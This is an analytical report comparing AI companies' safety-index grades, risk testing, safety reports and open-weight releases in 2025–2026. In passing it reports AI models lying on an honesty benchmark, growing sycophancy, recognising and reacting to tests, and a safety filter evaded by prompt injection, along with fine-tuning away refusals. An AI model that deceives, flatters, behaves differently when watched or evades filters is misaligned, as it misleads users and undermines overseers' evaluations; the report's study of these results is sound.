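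These scores look much harsher than the index's grades mostly because the scales differ. The lowest score that earns a C- is about 40% of the index's maximum, and the lowest that earns Anthropic's B- is about 63%, so both companies score nearly twice as high in the index as in the SaferAI study. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own reviewers set the grades and did not have to hold companies to the standards of nuclear power stations. The two ratings also cover different documents, because Meta and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in April 2026, after the study. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in 2025 therefore doesn't conflict with its slightly lower grade in 2026.

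Other companies in the study shared some of xAI's failings. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most left themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider", and several measured their own risk relative to competitors. The study includes frameworks from companies outside the United States, such as Canada's Cohere and the Emirati company G42.

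AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives a very different picture of Meta. As of 13 July 2025 it gave the company 5%, compared with 21% for Google DeepMind. It rates what companies do about extreme risks across seven areas, none of which is the written framework as such:

| Area | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
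| Preventing AI from secretly working against its developers | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

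Most of Meta's 5% comes from its contribution to safety research. It received almost nothing for assessing risks and nothing for preventing misuse or for planning, which are the activities its framework describes. In 2025, SaferAI rated Meta's written commitments about as good as Google DeepMind's, while AI Lab Watch rated its work on extreme risks far behind Google DeepMind's. The two results are compatible because a company can write down a sensible procedure well before it has done much of the work the procedure calls for. Both ratings predate version 2 of Meta's framework and the tests that Meta reported for Muse Spark in April 2026, so the 5% may no longer be accurate.

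DeepSeek is the only Chinese company in the AI Lab Watch table. It had no framework and xAI was about to publish one, yet their scores were only two percentage points apart. OpenAI, the lowest of the leading three, scored 17%, compared with 5% for Meta and 1% for DeepSeek.

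## Risk testing, safety reports and speed of release

In the risk assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade the tests a company has run, not the commitments in its safety framework. In July 2026 they gave the leading three companies a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

On the institute's written scale, a C means partial testing with little outside input, a D means fragmented testing with weak methods and no outside review, and an F means "no credible assessment". Two of the six indicators did not distinguish the companies, because none had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm or commissioned independent experts to check its own evaluations. The differences come from the other four indicators: dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation (the methods a company uses to bring out a model's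 full abilities), outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws.

### What the companies published

| | Muse Spark (Meta) | Grok 4.1 (xAI) | GLM-5 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Safety report of more than 150 pages | Model card of 6 pages | Technical report with one cybersecurity score |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested; "high risk" before safeguards | Tested; no risk level | No details |
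| Cyberattacks | Tested; "moderate or lower" | Tested; no risk level | A capability score |
| Speeding up AI research | Tested, as part of loss of control; "moderate or lower" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deception | Tested, partly as loss of control | Tested; no risk level | Nothing |
| Outside testers before release | Eight organizations | None named | None |
| Link to the release decision | Two officers set the risk level, which determined the safeguards | None given | None given |

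The institute's staff found no dangerous-capability evaluations of DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3 for any of these risks, and no outside testing of the three models.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, considers three ways a model could contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe. People with little skill could obtain weapons of limited impact, skilled groups could match the most dangerous known agents, and groups with extensive resources could develop new ones. Meta tested Muse Spark's scientific knowledge, its help with failed laboratory work and its use of biological design software. It also tested the model on practical steps in acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon, which it calls bottlenecks.

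Muse Spark scored well above human experts on some of the laboratory tests. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a catastrophe if released without safeguards, and that this met its "high risk" threshold. The finding is precautionary, since Meta did not show that anyone could carry out an attack with the model's help.

To reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release, Meta made the system refuse dangerous questions, added tools to detect persistent misuse and began monitoring users' behavior over longer periods. It published results for the refusals but withheld most details of the other safeguards, saying that disclosure would make them easier to evade.

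Meta's finished assistant refused 98% of one set of hazardous biology prompts, compared with 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This comparison probably favors Meta, because Meta tested its competitors' models through their developer interfaces, without any extra protections that those companies' consumer apps may have.

The assessment has gaps. Meta postponed a full study of new biological weapons until a later release calls for one. It also did not consider the possibility that attackers could retrain the model, because users had no access to the weights. Even so, an outsider can follow Meta's reasoning from the test results to a risk level, then to the safeguards and the decision to release.

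Meta's later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on another version of the model, reached the same finding on chemical and biological risk. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. It again released the model after adding safeguards.

### Similar scores, different conclusions

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes several of the tests that Meta later used. The human scores below are the ones xAI gives for comparison.

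| Test | Grok 4.1 | Muse Spark | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology (knowledge relevant to weapons) | 87% | 88% | 61% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 84% | 86% | 43% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 61% | 50% | 22% |
| ProtocolQA (failed experiments) | 79% | 87% | 79% |
| CyBench (hacking exercises) | 39% | 65% | none given |

The companies may have run the tests differently. For example, xAI used only the text questions in the virology test and WMDP. But the biology and chemistry results are close enough to raise the question of why only Meta assigned a risk level. Meta judged Muse Spark to be high risk before safeguards, partly because of scores like these. xAI observed that Grok 4.1 performed about as well as other frontier models and put filters on dangerous questions.

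The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, and 20% when the questions included a prompt injection, which is text designed to trick the filter. Only the first figure is within the 5% limit that xAI set in its December 2025 framework. The model may still refuse questions that the filter misses, so it may answer fewer than 20% of those with a prompt injection. xAI doesn't compare either figure with a limit in the card.

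Grok 4.1 also came close to the framework's dishonesty limit of 1 in 2. In reasoning mode, it lied in 49% of cases on the MASK benchmark, up from 43% for Grok 4. Its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, rose from 7% to 19%. xAI writes that honesty training reduced the model's lying, but gives no figure for Grok 4.1 without that training. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggested that xAI's effort to make the model more empathetic may have made it too eager to please.

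xAI did some things well. It removed the safeguards before testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses a question cannot show what it knows. It also disclosed that its earlier cards had reported refusal results for English prompts only, because of an error. But reviewers found "gaping holes", including the lack of any test of whether Grok could speed up AI research. The institute's grading sheet also omits a test that xAI did run, on whether Grok 4.1 could manipulate another model into saying a code word. Grok never succeeded, and one more benchmark would hardly have changed the grade.

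xAI's D- fits the written scale. Meta's D+ looks low by comparison, since the scale reserves a D for companies with no outside review and Meta had used several outside testers. Reviewers don't appear to have been lenient with Meta because it is American.

The other companies in the lower group could probably have matched xAI's grade with little effort. xAI tested for dangerous knowledge using public benchmarks, which another developer could run on its own model and write up in a few pages. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral therefore probably published nothing because they saw no need to run such tests or no benefit in publishing the results, rather than because they lacked money or expertise.

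### The Chinese models and Mistral

Z.ai published GLM-5's score on CyberGym, one of the tests Meta used for its risk assessment. CyberGym tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. GLM-5 scored 43.2%, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 43.5%. Meta considered its score alongside other hacking tests and concluded that the risk was moderate or lower. Z.ai presented its score as evidence of what GLM-5 can do, and the Future of Life Institute noted that the score was unrelated to risk assessment.

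The institute's distinction is reasonable, because outsiders can't tell from a score alone whether the developer considered the model dangerous or what it did in response. But xAI didn't assign a risk level either. It got credit because it chose a range of tests for their relevance to severe harm, described how it ran them and added filters in response to the biology and chemistry results. Z.ai would have to do more, but not much more, than move its CyberGym score into a safety document.

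Z.ai may also have done testing that it did not publish. According to the institute's sheet, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but the sheet gives no details of those evaluations. If the statement is accurate, Z.ai's F partly reflects poor disclosure. Z.ai also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so there is no independent account of pre-release testing.

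Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what developers or users intend. Yet the risk assessment sheet has no entry on misalignment for Qwen 3.5 Max. The domain covers only a company's current flagship, so the disclosure may have concerned another model. For the same reason, anything DeepSeek published about its earlier R1 model could not count toward V4's assessment.

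Mistral's F suggests that reviewers treated French and Chinese companies alike when tests were missing. Still, both American companies in the lower group published some tests, while none of the three Chinese companies published a risk assessment with results.

### Tests by competitors

Competitors have filled a few of the gaps. Meta tested several Chinese models, as well as its own, for social engineering, or manipulating people for purposes such as fraud. Meta's Muse Spark scored 57%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 54%, Qwen3 47% and DeepSeek V3 41%. The DeepSeek and Qwen models were older than the ones the institute graded, but the results show that outsiders can run this kind of test without the developer's help.

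Meta also ran its bottleneck tests on three unnamed open-source models. One scored 56% on biological threats, against 50% for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92% on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 67% to 53%. On these tests, an openly available model was therefore about as capable as Muse Spark, which Meta considered high risk without safeguards. Meta's report doesn't show whether the model was Chinese or whether its developer had assessed it, though the developer had much the same reason as Meta to do so.

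In September 2026 Anthropic's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, published test results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a newer model than the one the institute graded. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the team says it ran 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark on exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

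Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the benchmark, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, GLM went from no successes to some between two versions, and a dangerous-capability evaluation should catch that kind of change before release. A developer that tested only the earlier version would have missed it.

### Outside testers and rewards for finding flaws

Meta used a wide range of outside testers. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested the model's resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Irregular tested hacking. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biological risks. The testers finished before Meta began using the model widely inside the company, whereas OpenAI's finished only after broad internal use. The institute could not establish how independent Meta's testers were, because Meta had not specified what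 financial or commercial ties they had to it or how free they were to publish.

Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had observed, meaning that it often recognized it was being tested. Safety results would be unreliable if a model behaved better in tests than in ordinary use. Meta, which had an interest in playing down the result, followed up and found that this awareness affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release.

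When Meta announced its new framework, it promised to report where its evaluations fell short, and it did so on test awareness. Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 20% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2% from Meta's internal ones. This finding has implications for xAI, which measured Grok 4.1's honesty and sycophancy with public tests and does not discuss in its model card whether the model recognized them as tests.

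Meta and xAI earned little credit for their bug bounties from the Future of Life Institute. Meta pays up to $30,000, but according to the institute's grading sheet, its AI program covers only privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data. This doesn't match the institute's praise elsewhere in the report for Meta's bounties because they "cover catastrophic risk factors". xAI's program explicitly excludes model behavior and AI safety. By contrast, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological test questions. The institute found no public program at the three Chinese companies or Mistral.

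### How long safety reports take

If rapid release lowers this grade, we would expect safety documents to be late or missing. A rough check is to compare the date a model became generally available with the date of its first full safety document.

| Model | General release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
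| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 20 days |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | None by 3 June 2026 | More than 3 months |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | Before 3 June 2026 | None by 3 June 2026 | No document |

The date for Grok 4's card comes from its file name, so the 42-day figure is correct only if xAI had not posted an earlier version. The table's entries for models without a document are based on the institute's search.

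Some people used Grok 4.1 and Muse Spark before their general release. xAI (2025) describes a "silent rollout" of preliminary Grok 4.1 builds to a growing share of users from 1 to 14 November, so the first users had access 16 days before the model card appeared. Meta also gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of users, after carrying out preliminary risk assessments and turning on its chemical and biological safeguards.

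A late report doesn't necessarily mean late testing. Meta presents its results as the evidence behind the launch decision, which implies that it had them by 8 April. Outsiders still had to wait 20 days after the launch for the full evidence, but the delay seems to have had little effect on Meta's grade in the index. Meta published later than xAI did for Grok 4.1 but received the better grade, because reviewers had both documents by June and Meta's was far more thorough.

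A company can release models often and still report on them. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 by late July, less than four months after the original, and published a risk assessment for each. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February and had reached GLM-5.3 by September. These are too few models for a statistical test, but they give little support to the idea that rapid release is a separate cause of low grades. A company can still get credit for a report published a few weeks late, but it gets an F if it publishes nothing, however long it waits before a release.

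### The count of 857 Chinese models

A much larger count seems to show that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 8 October 2026, first claimed that Chinese developers had released 857 models since 2021 and given a safety result at launch for only nine, or about 1%.

The total of 857 models averages nearly three a week, so it must cover many more developers than the three in the index and many models besides flagships. Developers often release a model in several sizes, along with versions adapted for chat, coding or images. If each version counts separately, a family of ten adds ten to the total, even if the developer tests only the largest and the small ones pose little risk of severe harm. If one in ten of the 857 were a major release and all nine safety results came from that group, the share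 with results would be about 10%, which is still low but ten times the headline figure.

A strict requirement that results appear at launch would exclude the Grok 4 card, published 42 days after the model, and probably Meta's Muse Spark report. Meta's report is nevertheless by far the most detailed in the lower group. But a "safety result" could be much less than a dangerous-capability evaluation. A developer might report only how often its model refuses offensive requests, and reviewers would learn nothing from that about biological weapons or hacking.

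Nobody appears to have published a similar count for Meta or xAI. Both have released safety documents for several recent models, including three versions of Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. These are prominent models, so comparing them with every small Chinese release would exaggerate the difference. A fair comparison would count all of Meta's and xAI's models since 2021 in the same way, including the many versions of Llama. The 1% figure is evidence that published safety results are rare in China, but without that comparison it can't show how much rarer they are than at Meta or xAI.

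## Open weights

Four companies received an F in risk assessment in July 2026, and three of them (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) had released the weights of their flagship models. The fourth, Alibaba Cloud, had not, and neither had the five companies that passed. Open weights therefore predict an F as well as Chinese nationality does, with one exception each (Alibaba Cloud for open weights and Mistral, which is French, for nationality).

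The overall grades show a similar pattern. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that the top four companies are American and have closed models, while the companies with open weights cluster at the bottom. But xAI, which is American and closed, scored close to DeepSeek, which is Chinese and open. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the leading three might do well because they are American or because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest", but declined to speculate about which.

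### Which of the graded models are open

The Future of Life Institute records whether each company protects the weights of its flagship and which other models it has released.

| Company | Graded model | Weights | Open models listed | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | None | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Closed | gpt-oss | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Gemma | C (2.01) |
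| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | Llama | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Open | GLM-5 | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | Other Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Closed | Grok 1 | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Open | V4 | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Open | Mistral Large 3 | F (0.33) |

Eight of the nine companies have released the weights of some model, so they differ mainly in whether they release the weights of their best one. In a report carried by NDTV, AFP described all three Chinese companies as producers of open models. This is accurate but could mislead readers about Alibaba Cloud, because the Qwen model that reviewers graded is not open.

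Nobody outside the companies can download the weights of Qwen 3.5 Max, Muse Spark and Grok 4.1, so those weights have no license. Licenses for the open Chinese models have become looser. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reports that Alibaba limited the smallest and largest versions of Qwen 2.5 that it examined to research use, and that DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. Alibaba then released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 license and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, both of which allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

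A strict license mainly affects businesses that intend to obey it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download the same files and ignore the terms. Whether the weights are available therefore matters much more for safety than what the license permits, and the index counts only availability.

### What changes once the weights are public

Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards against this in V4, GLM-5 or Mistral Large 3. By contrast, Google lets customers fine-tune several Gemini models on its own platform, with safety measures in place.

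The developer also cannot see how people use an open model on their own computers. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in its Claude Code tool, concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it for espionage, banned the accounts and notified affected organizations. If the group had been running an open model on its own computers, the developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably would not have known about the espionage.

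A developer cannot withdraw or correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. DeepSeek could roll back a faulty update on its own website and API, but anyone who had already downloaded that version could keep using it.

In return, open weights let outsiders inspect a model far more closely. Researchers can examine its internal workings, retrain it to test how well its safeguards hold, and repeat one another's experiments on a version that the developer cannot change. DeepSeek also releases intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), so researchers can study how the model's behavior develops.

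A model's weights don't show which tests the developer ran, which results worried it or who approved the release. Most developers of open models also withhold their training data and code, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. For information sharing, Z.ai got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got a D-. None of the three did better than Meta, Alibaba Cloud or xAI.

### How much the index can penalize openness

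Open weights count against a company in only one of the 37 indicators, which measures whether the developer prevents users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning. It is one of nine indicators in current harms, one of the six domains. If reviewers weighted the nine equally, going from the worst to the best possible mark on this indicator would raise the overall score by 4.3 ÷ 9 ÷ 6, or about 0.08 points.

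If the three companies with open-weight flagship models all received zero on this indicator, giving them full marks instead would raise Z.ai to 0.96, DeepSeek to 0.55 and Mistral to 0.41. None would get a higher letter grade or move up in the ranking.

Reviewers can give an indicator more weight than this, but only a large increase would change the result. DeepSeek needed another 0.23 points to pass, so the fine-tuning indicator would have to make up about a third of the current harms grade. For Mistral, it would have to make up about half. Even an A+ for the whole current harms domain would leave DeepSeek below Meta.

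No known comment by the reviewers suggests that they gave the indicator such weight. In its summary of their comments on current harms, the institute discusses benchmarks, incidents and military use, but not open weights. None of its recommendations to Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral is to stop releasing weights or to make safeguards harder to remove.

Elsewhere, the index gives credit for openness. The privacy indicator includes whether customers can run a company's best model on their own machines, without sending their data to the developer. An indicator in the existential safety domain covers support for outside researchers, and the institute describes the open releases of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as "de facto deep access".

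Together, these credits could add at most about 0.10 points to the overall score, slightly more than the maximum penalty of 0.08. Private hosting is half of the privacy indicator, so it could add up to 0.04 points if the indicators are weighted equally. Access to models is one of three kinds of support for researchers, in a domain with only four indicators, and could add up to 0.06. The credit for research access was probably small, since every company in the lower group failed existential safety.

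The privacy sheet also appears to contain a mistake. It lists Meta's frontier weights as available for private hosting, but according to the fine-tuning sheet, Meta protects the weights of Muse Spark. The entry may date from when Llama was Meta's flagship. With equal weighting, the mistake could have raised Meta's score by at most 0.04 points.

### Open and closed companies in the lower group

The three companies with open flagships averaged 0.56 points in July 2026, and the other three in the lower group averaged 0.95. This gap of 0.39 is much larger than the 0.03 gap between the Western and Chinese companies in the same six. The next table shows where the larger gap comes from, again counting each letter grade at its lowest value.

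| Domain | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral (open) | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI (closed) | Closed minus open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F, F, F | D+, F, D- | +0.67 |
| Current harms | C-, D-, F | D-, C-, F | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | D-, F, F | C-, D-, D | +0.90 |
| Existential safety | F, F, F | F, F, F | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | F, F, F | D+, D-, F | +0.67 |
| Information sharing | D, D-, D- | D+, D, D | +0.30 |
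| Average over six domains | | | +0.42 |

Current harms is the only domain that directly penalizes open weights, and the two groups have the same letter grades in it. Most of the gap between them comes from safety frameworks, risk assessment and governance, where reviewers look for policies, tests and whistleblower protection, all of which a company can have while still releasing its weights.

The gap could also be a coincidence. There are 20 ways to assign six companies to two groups of three, and 3 of them would put the open group at least this far behind. Much of the gap depends on Meta. Without Meta, the closed companies would average 0.76 and lead by 0.20.

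### The cases that separate the causes

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud make the clearest comparison. Both are Chinese, neither has published a framework, and both failed risk assessment, but only Z.ai released its flagship's weights. Z.ai still scored 0.01 points higher, and the two companies received the same C- in current harms, which suggests that releasing weights does not lower a company's rating much. However, Z.ai answered the institute's survey and Alibaba Cloud did not, so better disclosure may have offset a small penalty for openness.

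xAI demonstrates that a company doesn't need open weights to fail. Its flagship was closed in both of the last two editions, yet its score fell by about half a point. DeepSeek's score fell by a similar amount, although it had released the weights of both R1 and V4. Neither change can have come from a switch between open and closed release.

Meta has moved away from open weights. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models were safer because more people could examine them and because they prevented a few companies from gaining too much power. By July 2025 he was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without releasing its weights.

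Meta's overall score rose by 0.22 points after it closed its weights, but the closure doesn't explain the rise. It should have helped Meta most directly in the current harms domain, where Meta's grade fell from D+ to D-. Reviewers criticized its record on children's safety, among other things. The gain must have come from the other domains, where reviewers praised Meta's more detailed framework and wider testing.

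The change may still have helped Meta indirectly. Meta relied on refusals and monitoring to reduce Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk. A user with the weights could have trained away the refusals and avoided the monitoring. Meta would have struggled to justify an open release under its own framework without first removing the dangerous knowledge or making the safeguards resistant to tampering.

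Meta has not given up open release entirely. In August 2026 it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times, too late to affect the July grades. If the institute treats Muse Glimmer as a flagship in a later edition, that edition will show whether Meta keeps its testing grade while losing marks for fine-tuning.

The strongest apparent evidence against openness is that the two lowest-scoring companies, Mistral and DeepSeek, both have open-weight flagship models, though both also lack a framework and published tests. Z.ai also has an open-weight flagship, but it scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek and received credit for being more transparent than the other Chinese companies.

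### Indirect effects on the grade

Open release can also lower a grade because it limits some of the safety measures that reviewers credit. The risk treatment indicator, for example, covers safeguards during deployment and continuous monitoring. Any company can report filters, account bans and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use on its own service, but if its model is open, these measures don't affect copies running elsewhere. The same limit applies to the "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" for which the institute praises Z.ai.

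Watermarking also depends on who runs the model. Google marks text by influencing which words Gemini generates, and it controls the system that generates them. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can leave out the watermarking step.

A worrying test result is also harder for a developer of open models to deal with. If OpenAI finds that a model could help with a biological attack, it can add filters and still sell access. A company that planned to release the weights would instead have to change the model itself, delay the release or keep the weights closed. It therefore has a motive to test less thoroughly or withhold the results. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek or Mistral reasoned this way, and Alibaba Cloud published no dangerous-capability tests for its closed flagship either.

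Open weights can also raise a developer's rating indirectly. Developers of open models cannot see most misuse, so they have less of it to report, and journalists have more trouble connecting it to them. The incidents the institute lists for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are a database leak, a privacy complaint and several cyberattacks against the companies. None involves harm by someone who had downloaded a model. Such harm may be rare, but the index would probably miss much of it.

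iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the startup Gray Swan found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate, though closed models from xAI and Google also did badly in a test of whether models cheat on tasks. This doesn't establish that openness makes models easier to manipulate, since the developers also differ in how much they invest in safety training.

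### Mistral's objection

Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV. Part of its defense is that businesses can add their own controls.

Mistral has a point about some of the measures. It cannot monitor or withdraw a copy of Mistral Large 3 on a customer's server, and the customer may have good reasons to want it there, such as keeping medical or legal records private. The customer may also know better than Mistral which controls are appropriate, since a hospital and a software company need different filters.

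Controls that customers add to an open model protect only against misuse that those customers want to prevent, and an attacker will not install them. Even well-meaning customers benefit from a model that is safe to begin with. iAfrica reported that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said anyone hosting an open model would want "reasonable alignment built in" by default.

Mistral could add most of what it lacks while keeping its weights open. It could publish a safety framework, name the person who decides on releases and adopt a whistleblowing policy. It could also have answered the survey. NDTV reports that, according to Tegmark, the institute asked it to do so "many, many times". Meta had a published framework while it was still releasing Llama, and Mistral promised one in Seoul.

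Developers can also test how dangerous an open model could become through retraining before they release it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. It trained a version to be more dangerous in biology and hacking, and reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even this version did not reach its "High" level of risk. Such a test gives some idea of what a skilled attacker could do with the weights, which ordinary refusal tests cannot.

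This example is limited because OpenAI has far more money than Mistral and kept its most capable models closed, which made a reassuring result easier to get. Still, a developer could run a smaller version of the test. It would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't recall the weights after releasing them.

A fairer index might therefore assess some safeguards differently for open models. Reviewers could look for tests of retrained versions, removal of dangerous material from the training data, and instructions for safe deployment, and they could give less weight to account monitoring. Even under these criteria, they would find no published tests from Mistral.

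### Why Chinese companies release weights

Many Chinese developers initially built on Meta's open-weight Llama models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. But by December 2025, 23 of the 25 highest-ranked open models on the Arena leaderboard were Chinese. The other two were Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b.

According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese companies see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Many also argue that outside developers who adapt a model help improve the technology and keep a community active around it. Open release appears to have worked, at least for reaching users. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

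Competition then put pressure on other developers to release open models. The search company Baidu had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but it released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, after rivals had succeeded with open ones. Customers have less reason to pay for a closed model when they can get one of similar quality for free under a permissive license.

American export controls may also have contributed. They limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and Meinhardt and colleagues found that many responded by designing models that need less computing power. Such models are attractive to download because customers can afford to run them. Releasing the weights also lets a company reach users without supplying all the computing power itself, which should matter more to DeepSeek or Z.ai than to Alibaba, which has a large cloud business.

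Chinese government support has played a substantial part, though Meinhardt and colleagues do not consider it the only cause and warn that it may not last. The practice therefore has some causes specific to China, even though Mistral follows it too and is treated no better in the index. Sabina Nong, who co-wrote the brief, later led the collection of evidence for the July 2026 index, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

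None of these reasons requires a company to publish less about safety. A developer seeking credibility abroad could release a risk assessment with its weights, which might earn it more trust. The commercial case for giving away the best model is also uncertain. Alibaba Cloud keeps Qwen 3.5 Max closed while releasing the weights of other models in the family, much as OpenAI and Google release gpt-oss and Gemma but keep their most capable models closed.

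## Current harms

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C- for current harms, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. This was the only domain in which a Chinese company scored higher than Meta. The institute's written scale defines a C as occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly under control, a D as frequent failures with serious harms poorly controlled, and an F as widespread failures.

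Reviewers considered four collections of safety benchmarks and five other indicators, including watermarking, incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud first scored above Meta in this edition, but DeepSeek's grade fell as far as Meta's, so the Chinese companies did not improve as a group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already given xAI an F, before the scandal over Grok's sexualized images and before the institute added an indicator for incidents. The images therefore can't fully explain xAI's poor record in this domain.

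### What the benchmarks ask of a model

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam check whether a model refuses harmful requests, including attempts to trick it. XSTest also checks whether the model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. BBQ tests for social prejudice with multiple-choice questions.

AIR-Bench, which Stanford also runs, sends a model 5,694 requests that conflict with government rules or company policies. The requests cover 314 categories of risk, and the model's score is the share it refuses. TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to score truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has six tests of traits such as honesty and resistance to manipulation.

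The next table gives the lower group's scores, with Google DeepMind's for comparison. Higher is better in the first three collections and lower is better in the last.

| Company | Version tested | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
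| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 (five of six tests) |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |

Mistral came last on all four collections, which largely explains its F. Alibaba Cloud had the best HELM Safety score of any company, and Z.ai had the best AIR-Bench score, just ahead of OpenAI.

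xAI's F is harder to explain from these numbers. Grok 4.3 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on three collections and beat it on the fourth, yet Google DeepMind received a C. Grok also did better than DeepSeek's model on two collections and about as well on the other two, and DeepSeek passed. The institute calls benchmark performance "the clearest dividing line in this domain", but something else must separate xAI from these two companies.

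Meta's Muse Spark has no score on any of the benchmarks, so they can't explain Meta's D-. Reviewers had to grade Meta on the other five indicators and whatever else they knew about the company. The grade therefore doesn't show how often Muse Spark refuses harmful requests, and the gap between Meta's and Z.ai's grades doesn't reflect a measured difference in how their models behave.

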